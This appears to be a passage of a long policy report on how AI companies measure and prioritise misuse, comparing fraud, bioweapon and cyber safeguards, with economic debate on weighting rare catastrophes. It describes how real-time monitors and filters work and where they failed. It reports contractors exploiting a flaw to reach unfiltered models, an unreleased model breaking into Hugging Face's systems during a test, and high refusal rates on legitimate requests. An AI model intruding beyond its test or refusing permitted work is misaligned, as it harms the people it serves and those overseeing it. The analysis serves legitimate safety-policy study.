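People who run open models on their own computers don't appear in these reports. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that attackers would run models this way within a year and that the companies would lose sight of them. That has only partly happened. The companies still found plenty of misuse in 2026, but one Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report ran a private model alongside Claude, and the British agency has seen attackers use open models. Offenders also spread their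 work over several companies' services, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted, so no single company sees all of it.

People with the most to fear from being caught have the strongest reason to avoid a monitored service. AI companies may therefore be less likely to notice someone planning a mass killing than a fraudster, who can open a new account after a ban.

### Which denominators would help

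The right denominator depends on the question:

- To find how common misuse is among users, a company would need to know how many people use its service and how many malicious ones it misses.
- To find the attempt rate, it would need the number of people able to commit the act, including those who never try.
- To compare motives, it would need to look equally hard for each one, or correct for the difference.
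- To estimate harm, it would need the number of victims and their losses for each offender.
- To find what AI adds, someone would have to count similar attacks carried out without AI, and those carried out with open or rival models.

A company could answer some of these questions by reviewing a random sample of accounts. Suppose it checked 10,000 and found 20 whose owners were committing fraud. The estimated rate would be 0.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.12 to 0.31 percent. That would be accurate enough to be useful if reviewers could reliably recognise fraud, which can be hard. In the case of the dating apps, each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and a reviewer could not have told from it how the studio made its money.

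The same sample would be too small to tell the company much about how often people attempt pathogen attacks. If the company found no attempts among the 10,000 accounts, the upper bound under the rule of three would be 300 per million users. Righetti's estimate for science graduates who could carry out an attack is 10,000 times lower, at 0.03 attempts per million people a year.

Monitoring every user would only partly reduce the uncertainty. If a company with 100 million users could catch half of all attempts and found none in a year, the upper bound would be 0.06 per million users, still twice Righetti's figure. That bound would also cover only people willing to use a monitored service to plan an attack. AI companies could measure the base rate of fraud on their services fairly soon, but the rate of attempted pathogen attacks would remain uncertain even with excellent monitoring.

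### Is most misuse financial?

The answer depends heavily on what one counts.

| Measure | Most prominent motive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's published cases | Political or military aims | The company chose them for novelty |
| Messages sent to Claude | Copying the model | A message isn't a measure of harm |
| Complaints and losses reported to the FBI | Money | Victims of spying and propaganda rarely file such complaints |
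| The 832 banned accounts | Unknown | No breakdown by motive |

Anthropic's report describes six hacking groups, nine influence operations, six weapons cases, five biological cases and one scam. Only four of these 27 cases, three of the hacking groups and the dating-app scam, are clearly crimes for profit. A few others, such as the French advertising agency, could count because someone was working for pay. Even with those included, the published cases don't support the claim that most misuse is financially motivated.

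Distillation is by far the largest kind of observed misuse by volume. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba, about 64 times the number of messages from the dating apps. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar attempt to extract its models' reasoning. The motive is commercial, but very different from that of stealing from individuals. Distillation could also affect other kinds of misuse, because Anthropic found that the safeguards on its models don't carry over to the copies.

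The case that most AI misuse is financially motivated is stronger if one counts victims. Investment fraud accounted for most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The bureau's complaint centre collects reports of internet crime, so its data would show mostly financial misuse even if spies and propagandists used AI just as often. But those groups would have to be extremely active to match the number of people who commit ordinary fraud, and research on underground forums also found that AI was used mostly in schemes to make money.

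Most misuse is probably financially motivated, measured by the number of offenders and direct victims. There was already an enormous amount of fraud before AI, and there is evidence that fraudsters have adopted it. AI companies could test this claim directly by publishing the motive, where known, for every account they ban.

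## Where does the companies' safeguard effort go?

AI companies don't publish what they spend on preventing each kind of misuse, so outsiders have to judge by visible signs. The main ones are the tests a company runs before release, its filters on live conversations, the outside experts it brings in, its checks on users who want fuller access, and the accounts it bans. These signs are rough, since ten cheap tests may cost less than one good laboratory trial.

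A system card is the safety document a company publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains enough detail for readers to compare three kinds of misuse.

| | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | Fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of what the model can do | Eight, plus two that OpenAI is retiring | Six automated tests, plus attempts to hack a real browser and operating system | None in the capability assessment |
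| Tests of whether it refuses | Yes | Yes | Yes, among general safety tests |
| Dedicated real-time monitor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Outside specialists | SecureBio | Irregular, a security company | None in the capability assessment |
| Fuller access for vetted users | Organisations | Organisations and individuals | No programme |
| Action against accounts | Set risk levels can trigger closer review | Set risk levels can trigger closer review | Bans under the usage policy |

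A capability test measures how much a model could help an attacker if its safeguards failed. In one test, Astra correctly answered 56 percent of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, while 36 human experts averaged 22 percent. OpenAI gives no comparable figure for how many people Astra could defraud of their savings.

OpenAI checks how Astra responds when someone asks for help with fraud. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra handles such requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it carries out tasks for a user. This comparison doesn't show how much a fraudster could gain by getting past the refusals.

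The real-time monitor works in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers. For higher-risk uses, other detectors look for suspicious patterns inside Astra as it writes, and the answer pauses while a separate check tests whether it is harmful. A request for a scam letter falls under neither topic, so this monitor would normally let it through.

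OpenAI's cyber threat model includes crime for profit only on a huge scale. One of its three catastrophic scenarios is an intrusion into international financial systems that does billions of dollars in damage. The other two are a self-spreading attack on widely used software and the disruption of critical infrastructure.

The system card also gives a figure fairly close to a budget for one part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks, which used computing power equal to about 200,000 hours on an A100, an older AI chip. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost about $400,000, not counting the models that carried out the attacks. The search covered both biology and cybersecurity, so the figure doesn't show which got more. OpenAI also says that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, but that figure is for monitoring unauthorised actions by its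 own models, not misuse by customers.

The next table compares the three companies. Google's entries mostly show which harms its rules cover, and a rule is weaker evidence of effort than a filter or test in operation.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical misuse | Real-time filters, exemptions for vetted users, bounties for jailbreaks | Real-time monitor, outside testing, access programme for organisations | Threshold in its framework |
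| Cyber misuse | Filters on released models, one model held back, no misuse threshold in its main policy | Real-time monitor, outside testing, access programme, two thresholds | Threshold in its framework, and a Google team that tracks attackers |
| Fraud and scams | Usage policy, investigations and bans | Usage policy, refusal tests, investigations and bans | Usage rules, no threshold for fraud |

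The page counts in Anthropic's February Risk Report also reflect the company's priorities. The report devotes 45 pages to sabotage by AI models, 24 to chemical and biological weapons, and 5 to automated research. It has no separate section on hacking or fraud by people.

### Filters against biological weapons

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for stronger safeguards with four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. The filters would score each answer repeatedly as the model wrote it, so they could stop it partway through. Anthropic released its first models with the stronger safeguards in May 2025.

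By February 2026, Anthropic was also vetting users for exemptions and using bug bounties to test its filters. But Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model, had only basic safeguards, such as training to avoid harmful answers and a way for people to report vulnerabilities.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons higher than the risk from known ones, yet it listed more safeguards for known weapons. For those it listed filters, vetting and bounties, and for novel weapons only "ongoing capabilities monitoring", with filters as a possible addition. The ratings describe the risk that remains after safeguards, so the rating for known weapons was low partly because Anthropic had already done so much about them. The existing filters probably also catch some requests about novel weapons.

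The measured performance of such filters depends heavily on who writes the test. In OpenAI's own evaluation, Astra responded safely to 99.8 percent of the most severe biology prompts, even without the monitor. SecureBio found that a version with safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio thought Astra should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio may apply a stricter standard, but a company that published only the first figure would make its safeguards look much more reliable.

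### The eleven-month gap

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where people rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

A setting meant only for internal use had switched off blocking and logging, so finding a suspicious conversation later required going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

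After discovering the gap, Anthropic used a Claude model to search everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful applications.

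The gap accidentally created something like an audit of 50,000 people with unfiltered access. If the review would have caught every attempt to make a weapon, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 60 attempts per million people over the eleven months. We can infer little from this about the general public, because these people were doing paid work and most presumably didn't know the filters were off. The bound is also 2,000 times Righetti's yearly estimate for capable science graduates, so it is too high to test his estimate.

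An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. One of these models, Mythos Preview, was among Anthropic's most capable and was available this way without biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it.

These failures happened in biology, where Anthropic has made its most visible effort against misuse. Counting its layers of protection would not have revealed them, so the tables above can show where a company directs its effort but not whether its safeguards cover everyone. If Anthropic could miss a gap in biology for eleven months, it could plausibly miss one for longer in an area it examines less closely.

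### How cyber safeguards grew

Safeguards against hacking have expanded quickly as models' hacking skills have improved. Scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By December, OpenAI was planning as though every new model might reach its High threshold for cybersecurity. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as reaching that threshold.

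Mythos Preview then became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Anthropic held the model back because of its hacking abilities and that only some US agencies had access. Anthropic did this even though its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyber misuse. A company can therefore take a drastic step that its framework doesn't require, but it could decide differently next time.

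Anthropic uses classifiers as one of the safeguards on the models it sells. It has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

OpenAI has combined stricter defaults with a trusted-access programme called Daybreak, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. Organisations can apply for their staff, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. OpenAI gives the most suspicious accounts a version of Astra that refuses a wider range of requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

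The Chinese company Moonshot can't rely on account checks in the same way, because it lets people download its models. Instead, it removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Much of hacking is ordinary programming and network administration, so it may be hard to remove the dangerous part without making the model worse at legitimate work.

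Open models also limit how long a restricted release can help defenders. In 2025 tests, the AI Security Institute found that open models trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months in cyber ability, and it later measured a narrower gap. Holding back a model may give defenders months to fix their software, but probably not years.

### What the Critical rating required

Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating affects when the company can release a model. A Critical rating also requires it to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

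On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development and release and paused many jobs until they met stricter security rules, but some training and testing continued. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

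It is debatable whether this was the halt that the framework required. The framework doesn't define how strong the Critical standard must be or require an outsider to approve it, so OpenAI could end a halt by writing a standard and deciding that its safeguards met it. The rating and the approval also came together, so Astra was never officially Critical while lacking sufficient safeguards.

Only part of the delays can count as effort against misuse by people, because they had a second cause. During a test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards and didn't restart one large training run until 28 August.

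The evidence for the rating was strong but uneven. Without expert guidance, Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a browser and build a working attack on a version that lacked some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump in outside testing. Success on hard challenges rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for Astra, but neither model solved any of the seven most difficult. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", so OpenAI's own experiments support the rating better than Irregular's tests do.

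In every completed run in December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the hardest simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute had built. The network had stronger security than the one Mythos Preview beat in April and no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

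The attack was easier because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The test therefore measured what an attacker might do to an unmonitored company if OpenAI's safeguards failed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

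The price also matters for ordinary crime. If each attack costs $50 in computing, a gang that expects one victim in a hundred to pay a $10,000 ransom would take in an average of $100 per attack, twice its computing cost. OpenAI built the Critical safeguards to prevent catastrophes, but they may do more good day to day by keeping this ability from extortionists.

### Who gets blocked by mistake

Stricter filters also stop people with good reasons for asking. SecureBio found that the safeguarded version of Astra wrongly refused 4.7 percent of harmless biology requests, up from 1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test, the rate rose from 1.1 to 2.2 percent.

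When attackers are rare, nearly everyone a filter blocks is innocent. Suppose a company receives a million harmless biology requests and 100 dangerous ones. At the rates SecureBio measured, it would refuse 47,000 of the harmless requests and 83 of the dangerous ones, so 99.8 percent of refusals would be mistakes. In practice it would probably refuse fewer harmless requests, because test questions tend to be harder than everyday ones. But even if it refused only a tenth as many, more than 98 percent of refusals would be mistakes.

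Some companies have restricted legitimate users much more, at least for a while. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it released Fable 5. Exemptions help scientists at large institutions most. OpenAI's biology programme is open to vetted organisations, so a student or independent researcher may have to use the standard version.

Many security researchers have also encountered high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

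The Astra system card shows how much this kind of access matters. Standard Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, while the version for trusted defenders completed 92 percent. Such an exploit is a small program that shows a flaw is real and helps defenders decide what to fix first. For simulated attacks that a company authorises on its own systems, the completion rates were 7.4 and 76.9 percent. A defender who hasn't yet passed the vetting therefore gets very little help with this work, and may give up waiting and turn to an open model that nobody monitors.

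Safeguard mistakes also affect people who have nothing to do with security. OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agents and tasks with no obvious link to hacking. Restricting a whole model can also leave out important defenders. While Anthropic was holding back Mythos Preview, the National Security Agency had access but CISA, the US agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, did not.

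### The second route for fraud

A fraud filter as strict as the biology filters would block far more legitimate work. A question about making a virus more contagious is unusual in itself, but businesses ask people to pay overdue invoices all the time, and such a request is suspicious only if the invoice is fake. The lack of a dedicated real-time monitor for fraud is therefore weak evidence that companies neglect fraud.

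Investigators can learn more from an account's behaviour over time. In the dating-app case, the 2.36 million messages in two weeks revealed far more than any single conversation. Anthropic and OpenAI have staff who look for such patterns, follow up tips from other companies and ban the accounts they find. Their usage policies forbid fraud, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse to help with some of it.

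This work usually begins after an offender has started using the model, and a banned offender can often open another account. It also depends on someone noticing, as WhatsApp did with the Cambodian scam network.

The cyber safeguards also apply to extortionists, so not all common crime gets weaker safeguards. But fraud has fewer binding protections. A swindler who needs help gaining someone's trust mainly faces refusals and the risk of a ban, even though fraud makes up about 85 percent of the internet-crime losses reported to the FBI.

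The companies catch fraudsters and publish some of the cases, so "neglect" is too strong a word for how they treat fraud. But they handle it through a separate process, about which they have promised much less. OpenAI and Anthropic could be spending a great deal on fraud, perhaps more than on biology, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

The difference affects what the public learns when a safeguard fails. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological filters in a Risk Report that its policy required it to publish. If its fraud monitoring had failed for eleven months, that policy would not have required disclosure, because it covers only catastrophic risks. Anthropic might still have published the failure in a threat report, but it chooses which cases those reports include.

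The choice of which harms a framework covers also affects which models go on sale. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI prepared an internal report on its safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on that report, and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. If a test had shown that Astra could double a scammer's income, the Preparedness Framework wouldn't have required OpenAI to delay the release, though the company could have done so anyway, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

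## Is it right to put rare catastrophes first?

A company that puts pathogens ahead of fraud gives up some protection against everyday harm to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that may never happen. Economists, lawyers and philosophers have long debated this kind of choice, mostly in relation to climate change and terrorism, and much of what they say applies to AI misuse.

### How the worst cases can dominate expected harm

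A few extreme outcomes can account for most of the expected harm even if they are very unlikely. Whether they do depends on how fast probability falls as damage rises.

Suppose attacks come in six sizes, killing 10,000 people, 100,000, and so on up to a billion. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack five times rarer, each size adds twice as many expected deaths as the size below it. The billion-death attack is 3,125 times rarer than the smallest one but accounts for about half of all expected deaths. If each tenfold increase instead makes an attack 20 times rarer, the smallest attacks account for about half of expected deaths and the largest for less than 2 percent. No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so the record can't show which pattern is closer to the truth.

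The economist Martin Weitzman argued that this kind of ignorance itself makes the tail heavier. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Take a quantity that varies along a bell curve, where nobody knows how wide the curve is.
2. Estimate the width from a limited number of observations. They make a very wide curve unlikely but can't rule it out.
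3. To forecast the next outcome, average over all the widths that remain possible. The result has a fatter tail than a bell curve, because the widest curves put far more probability on extreme outcomes.
4. Weigh each outcome by how much people would suffer from it. If suffering rises steeply enough as people come close to losing everything, it grows faster than the probability shrinks, and the expected loss has no finite value.

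Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". To get a finite answer, an analyst has to limit how bad the worst outcome can be, which he compares to putting a price on the survival of civilisation. The answer depends heavily on the limit chosen. In one of his illustrations, a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life would justify giving up about 83 percent of consumption to avoid it. More data doesn't solve the problem, because nearly all of it concerns ordinary outcomes.

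Weitzman objected to analysts who treat small, uncertain probabilities as zero, but he didn't claim to know how much extra caution the theorem calls for. He also worried less about biotechnology than about climate change, partly because evolution has already tried countless genetic combinations, so genes from modified crops are unlikely to take over in the wild. That argument is less reassuring when someone is trying to cause harm.

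The main reply came from another economist, William Nordhaus. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, showed that a fat tail isn't enough to produce an infinite expected loss. In his simplified version, k measures how quickly probability falls as losses get worse, and α measures how strongly people want to avoid large losses. The quantity that Weitzman worried about stays finite as long as:

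α < k + 1

Nordhaus took k to be about 3, based on data that included economic collapses in 188 countries since 1950. The theorem would then hold only if α were at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show.

Nordhaus also pointed out that extreme outcomes should affect a policy only if the policy can change them. If an asteroid were too big to deflect, the damage it would do would not justify spending money on trying. Similarly, the worst biological attacks might come from states with their own scientists, who don't need a chatbot. A company can count only the catastrophic risk that its safeguards remove, which could be much smaller than the total.

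### When tiny probabilities justify anything

Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. Pascal is almost certain the man is lying, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until the expected value favours handing over the wallet.

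Nordhaus gives the example of a killer asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the assumptions Weitzman used, society should pay even if the chance of impact were one in 10²⁰, or far smaller. The same reasoning could justify almost any precaution, including two that contradict each other.

Current estimates of the probability of misuse are much higher than that. Righetti's median for an epidemic caused by a small group was 0.15 percent a year without his AI scenario, and Anthropic's range for novel weapons runs from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. People routinely insure against risks of that size. These estimates also have some evidence behind them, such as past plots and laboratory trials, whereas the mugger only promises a larger payoff.

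The objection is stronger when the case for priority relies on human extinction. If 10 trillion people could live in the future, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10,000 lives. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, so hardly any evidence could change the conclusion. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the expected loss from the same chance is eight lives.

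### Can society learn from the first disaster?

Most safety rules come from accidents. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that carmakers were mass-producing cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. They think society could withstand that delay, terrible as it was, because car crashes could do only limited harm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, likewise argue that an irreversible or global disaster would remove the feedback that gradually made other industries safer. Weitzman wrote that climate change, which unfolds over centuries, leaves more time for corrections than a biotechnology disaster would.

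With fraud, by contrast, banks can study the first thousand cases and change their checks before the next thousand. That doesn't help the first victims, some of whom will never recover their savings, but it limits the total harm.

Society can learn about pathogen attacks without suffering one. Police can study failed plots, researchers can run trials with novices, and natural epidemics show how well hospitals and governments cope. Learning this way is slower and less certain than learning from actual attacks, but it weakens the claim that society has to get everything right in advance.

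The companies' own decisions can also be irreversible. A company can loosen a strict filter later if it proves unnecessary, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. This seems to me a better argument for caution about releasing open models than for any particular division of a safety budget.

### Slow defences and damage nobody can pay for

Repairing software is usually easier than protecting people. A developer can fix a flaw in days and send the fix to millions of computers at almost no cost. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and health workers then had to inject people one at a time. Preventing an attack with a new pathogen is worth more if defenders need a year to respond than if they need a week.

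The contrast is less sharp in practice, because a software fix protects only the people who install it. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind WannaCry about two months before the attack. Fraud can't be patched, because it exploits the victim's judgement. And slow vaccines are as much a reason to invest in faster ones as to restrict chatbots.

Catastrophes also cost more than the company responsible can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal scholar Steven Shavell described how someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of a $16 trillion pandemic. The expected harm is $16 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion. That gives it a financial reason to spend only a sixteenth as much on prevention as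 the risk warrants.

Insurance doesn't necessarily fill the gap. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $35 billion, and most then excluded terrorism from their policies, according to Mueller and Stewart's *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011). They resumed covering it after the US government agreed to share the risk.

An AI company could afford to compensate many victims of fraud, but it rarely has to, because victims usually don't know whether a swindler used AI, let alone which model. Liability therefore gives companies too little reason to prevent either fraud or catastrophes, which is an argument for outside rules on both. The argument is particularly strong for catastrophes, because even a perfect court system couldn't make a company pay damages larger than everything it owns.

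### Should AI companies leave fraud to others?

Police, banks, card companies and insurers already work against fraud, and some of them can stop it more easily than AI companies can. A bank can see that a customer is about to send her savings to a new account abroad, while an AI company may see only the friendly letter that a scammer asked its model to write. Far fewer organisations can stop a model from teaching someone to make a weapon. If each organisation does what it does best, AI companies should concentrate on the harms that others can't handle.

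One argument for putting rare catastrophes first assumes that others, such as police and banks, have enough resources to deal with common crimes. Mueller and Stewart cite Veronique de Rugy's finding that US federal spending on counter-terrorism had grown enormously by 2008, while spending on protection against fraud and violent crime had not. Police forces that were already short of resources may struggle if AI multiplies the number of attempted crimes. AI companies can also see signs of fraud that banks can't, such as one account writing to thousands of people under different names.

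The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the division of labour much further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that society should become more resilient to misuse rather than rely on restricting models. A model that writes a persuasive email usually lacks the context to distinguish marketing from a scam, so they would put the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters. They also warn that trying to keep powerful models in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

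Their conclusion on fraud is close to what the companies already do. The two sides disagree mainly about weapons, where a dangerous request is easier to recognise. Even there, restrictions and resilience are compatible, because resilience to pandemics takes years to build and restrictions can provide some of that time, at least until open models catch up.

### Does fear distort the priorities?

People may give too much weight to dreadful outcomes because they stop thinking about probability. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) describes an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a bad outcome. The table gives the median answers.

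| | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The chance of a shock rose 99-fold, but the amount people would pay to avoid it rose by less than half. In his own experiment, Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. Raising the risk tenfold increased the average answer by 173 percent when the description was plain and by 81 percent when it was gruesome. The difference between these increases wasn't statistically significant, so this is much weaker evidence than the shock experiment.

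People are poor at comparing small probabilities even when they feel no strong emotion. In another study Sunstein cites, people offered to pay about the same for insurance whether the risk was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in 10 million. Estimates of how many people would attempt a pathogen attack vary over a similar range, so intuition is little help in choosing among them.

But people sometimes ignore small risks instead. When researchers told participants that the risk of dying on a single car trip was 0.00000025, 90 percent said they wouldn't wear a seat belt, apparently because they treated the risk as zero. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests that drawing attention to disasters can correct this neglect. He also accepts that focusing on the worst case can be sensible when nobody can assign probabilities. So psychology gives us reason to distrust our instincts about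 pathogens, but it doesn't show whether companies worry too much or too little.

### What counter-terrorism spending had to achieve

After 2001 the United States sharply increased its spending on homeland security. Mueller and Stewart asked how many attacks the extra money would have to prevent to be worthwhile. Their formula for the benefit is:

probability of a successful attack × losses from it × reduction in risk

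They set this equal to the extra cost, which they put at $75 billion a year, and generously assumed that the spending had cut risk by 45 percentage points. They could then calculate how often attacks would have to succeed without it:

| Damage per attack | Attacks needed for the spending to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | 33 a year |
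| $200 billion, as on 11 September 2001 | About one a year |
| $5 trillion, a nuclear bomb in New York | One every 30 years |

Attacks outside war zones were nowhere near that frequent, so Mueller and Stewart concluded that the spending was excessive. They thought the money would have saved far more lives in areas such as vaccination and road safety.

Their last row partly supports the other side, since one sufficiently large disaster could justify even this enormous budget. They reply that anyone worried about nuclear terrorism should spend on preventing it rather than on guarding thousands of ordinary buildings. That is a fair criticism of general security spending, but it applies less to a filter for dangerous biology questions, which is already quite specific.

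Filters are also much cheaper. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on biological safeguards that remove a tenth of the risk of a $16 trillion pandemic. By the same formula, the safeguards would break even if such an attack would otherwise happen once every 16,000 years. This leaves out the losses to scientists whose legitimate questions the filters block, which could be larger than the cost of running the filters.

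Mueller and Stewart rely on the historical record and put the burden of proof on anyone who expects terrorists to become much more destructive. AI that gives amateurs expert skills would be a good reason to expect it. The trial of mid-2025 models didn't settle whether AI can do this in a laboratory.

### How scoring systems rank risks wrongly

The Department of Homeland Security often scored a possible target out of 80 for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then added up to 20 points for likelihood. Mueller and Stewart object that this can favour a target nobody will attack. A target that scores 80 on the first part and zero for likelihood gets a total of 80, while one that scores 40 and 20 gets 60, although only the second is in any danger. If the department multiplied the scores, the first target would get zero and the second 800.

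Many organisations use a risk matrix instead, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticised these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Each cell covers a wide range of likelihoods and severities, so very different risks can get the same rating, and a smaller risk can even be rated higher than a larger one.

Suppose a matrix counts anything below a 10 percent yearly chance as "rare" and any damage above $1 billion as "severe". A 9 percent chance of losing $900 million is rare and not severe, so it gets the lowest rating. A 0.1 percent chance of losing $1.1 billion is rare but severe, so it gets a higher rating. Yet the expected loss is $81 million a year in the first case and $1.1 million in the second.

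Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random guessing when the more severe risks are also the less frequent ones, as is the case with pathogen misuse compared with fraud. Among AI companies, his criticism applies most directly to Cohere, which rated both likelihood and severity from low to very high, according to Stelling and colleagues. A framework that considers only severity doesn't need a matrix, but it has a bigger problem because it ignores likelihood.

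Such scales could be improved even if, as their defenders can argue, rough categories are all anyone has when the numbers are unknown. If each step on both scales stood for a tenfold change, adding the steps would amount to multiplying the quantities. For example, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is 10⁻³ and damage of $1 trillion is 10¹² dollars, so adding the exponents gives 9, or an expected loss of 10⁹ dollars ($1 billion) a year. Each category would still cover a wide range, but the scale would no longer obscure how much likelihood matters.

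### Convenience, reputation and the least protected victims

A more cynical explanation is that the companies prioritize whatever they can measure. OpenAI requires a tracked risk to be measurable, and Anthropic left persuasion out of its March 2025 policy because it didn't understand the capability well enough. Collman and colleagues object that ignorance is no reason to leave a danger out. They think Anthropic would need to argue that the risk of catastrophe from highly persuasive AI was below some stated level.

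Measurability only partly explains why the companies put rare catastrophes first. Test questions about biology are easy to score, but the overall risk of a pathogen attack is one of the hardest to measure, and the companies track it anyway. Losses from fraud are much easier to count. Requiring risks to be measurable also has a practical purpose, because a threshold that nobody can test would never trigger any safeguards.

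Companies may also put rare catastrophes first to protect their reputations. An AI company linked to a deadly epidemic might not survive, while one whose model wrote a share of the world's scam letters might never face a news story about it. There is no direct evidence that this is why companies chose their priorities. Even if it is, a selfish motive can lead to a sensible choice, and the public should want companies to fear causing an epidemic.

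The argument from fairness is harder to dismiss. Fraud often hurts people who have little protection, and cheaper attacks make poorer victims worth targeting. Total dollar losses don't show this. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, as economists often assume, losing $1,000 hurts a person with $2,000 about 69 times as much as it hurts a person with $100,000. Sunstein, who otherwise wants officials to pay close attention to the numbers, agrees that they should be particularly concerned about risks concentrated among the poor.

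Still, this doesn't clearly favour prioritising fraud over pathogens. Epidemics also tend to hit poor people hardest, since they are less able to work from home or pay for care. And the assumption that losses hurt more when people have less is also what gives catastrophes so much weight in Weitzman's argument.

### What outside critics say about the frameworks

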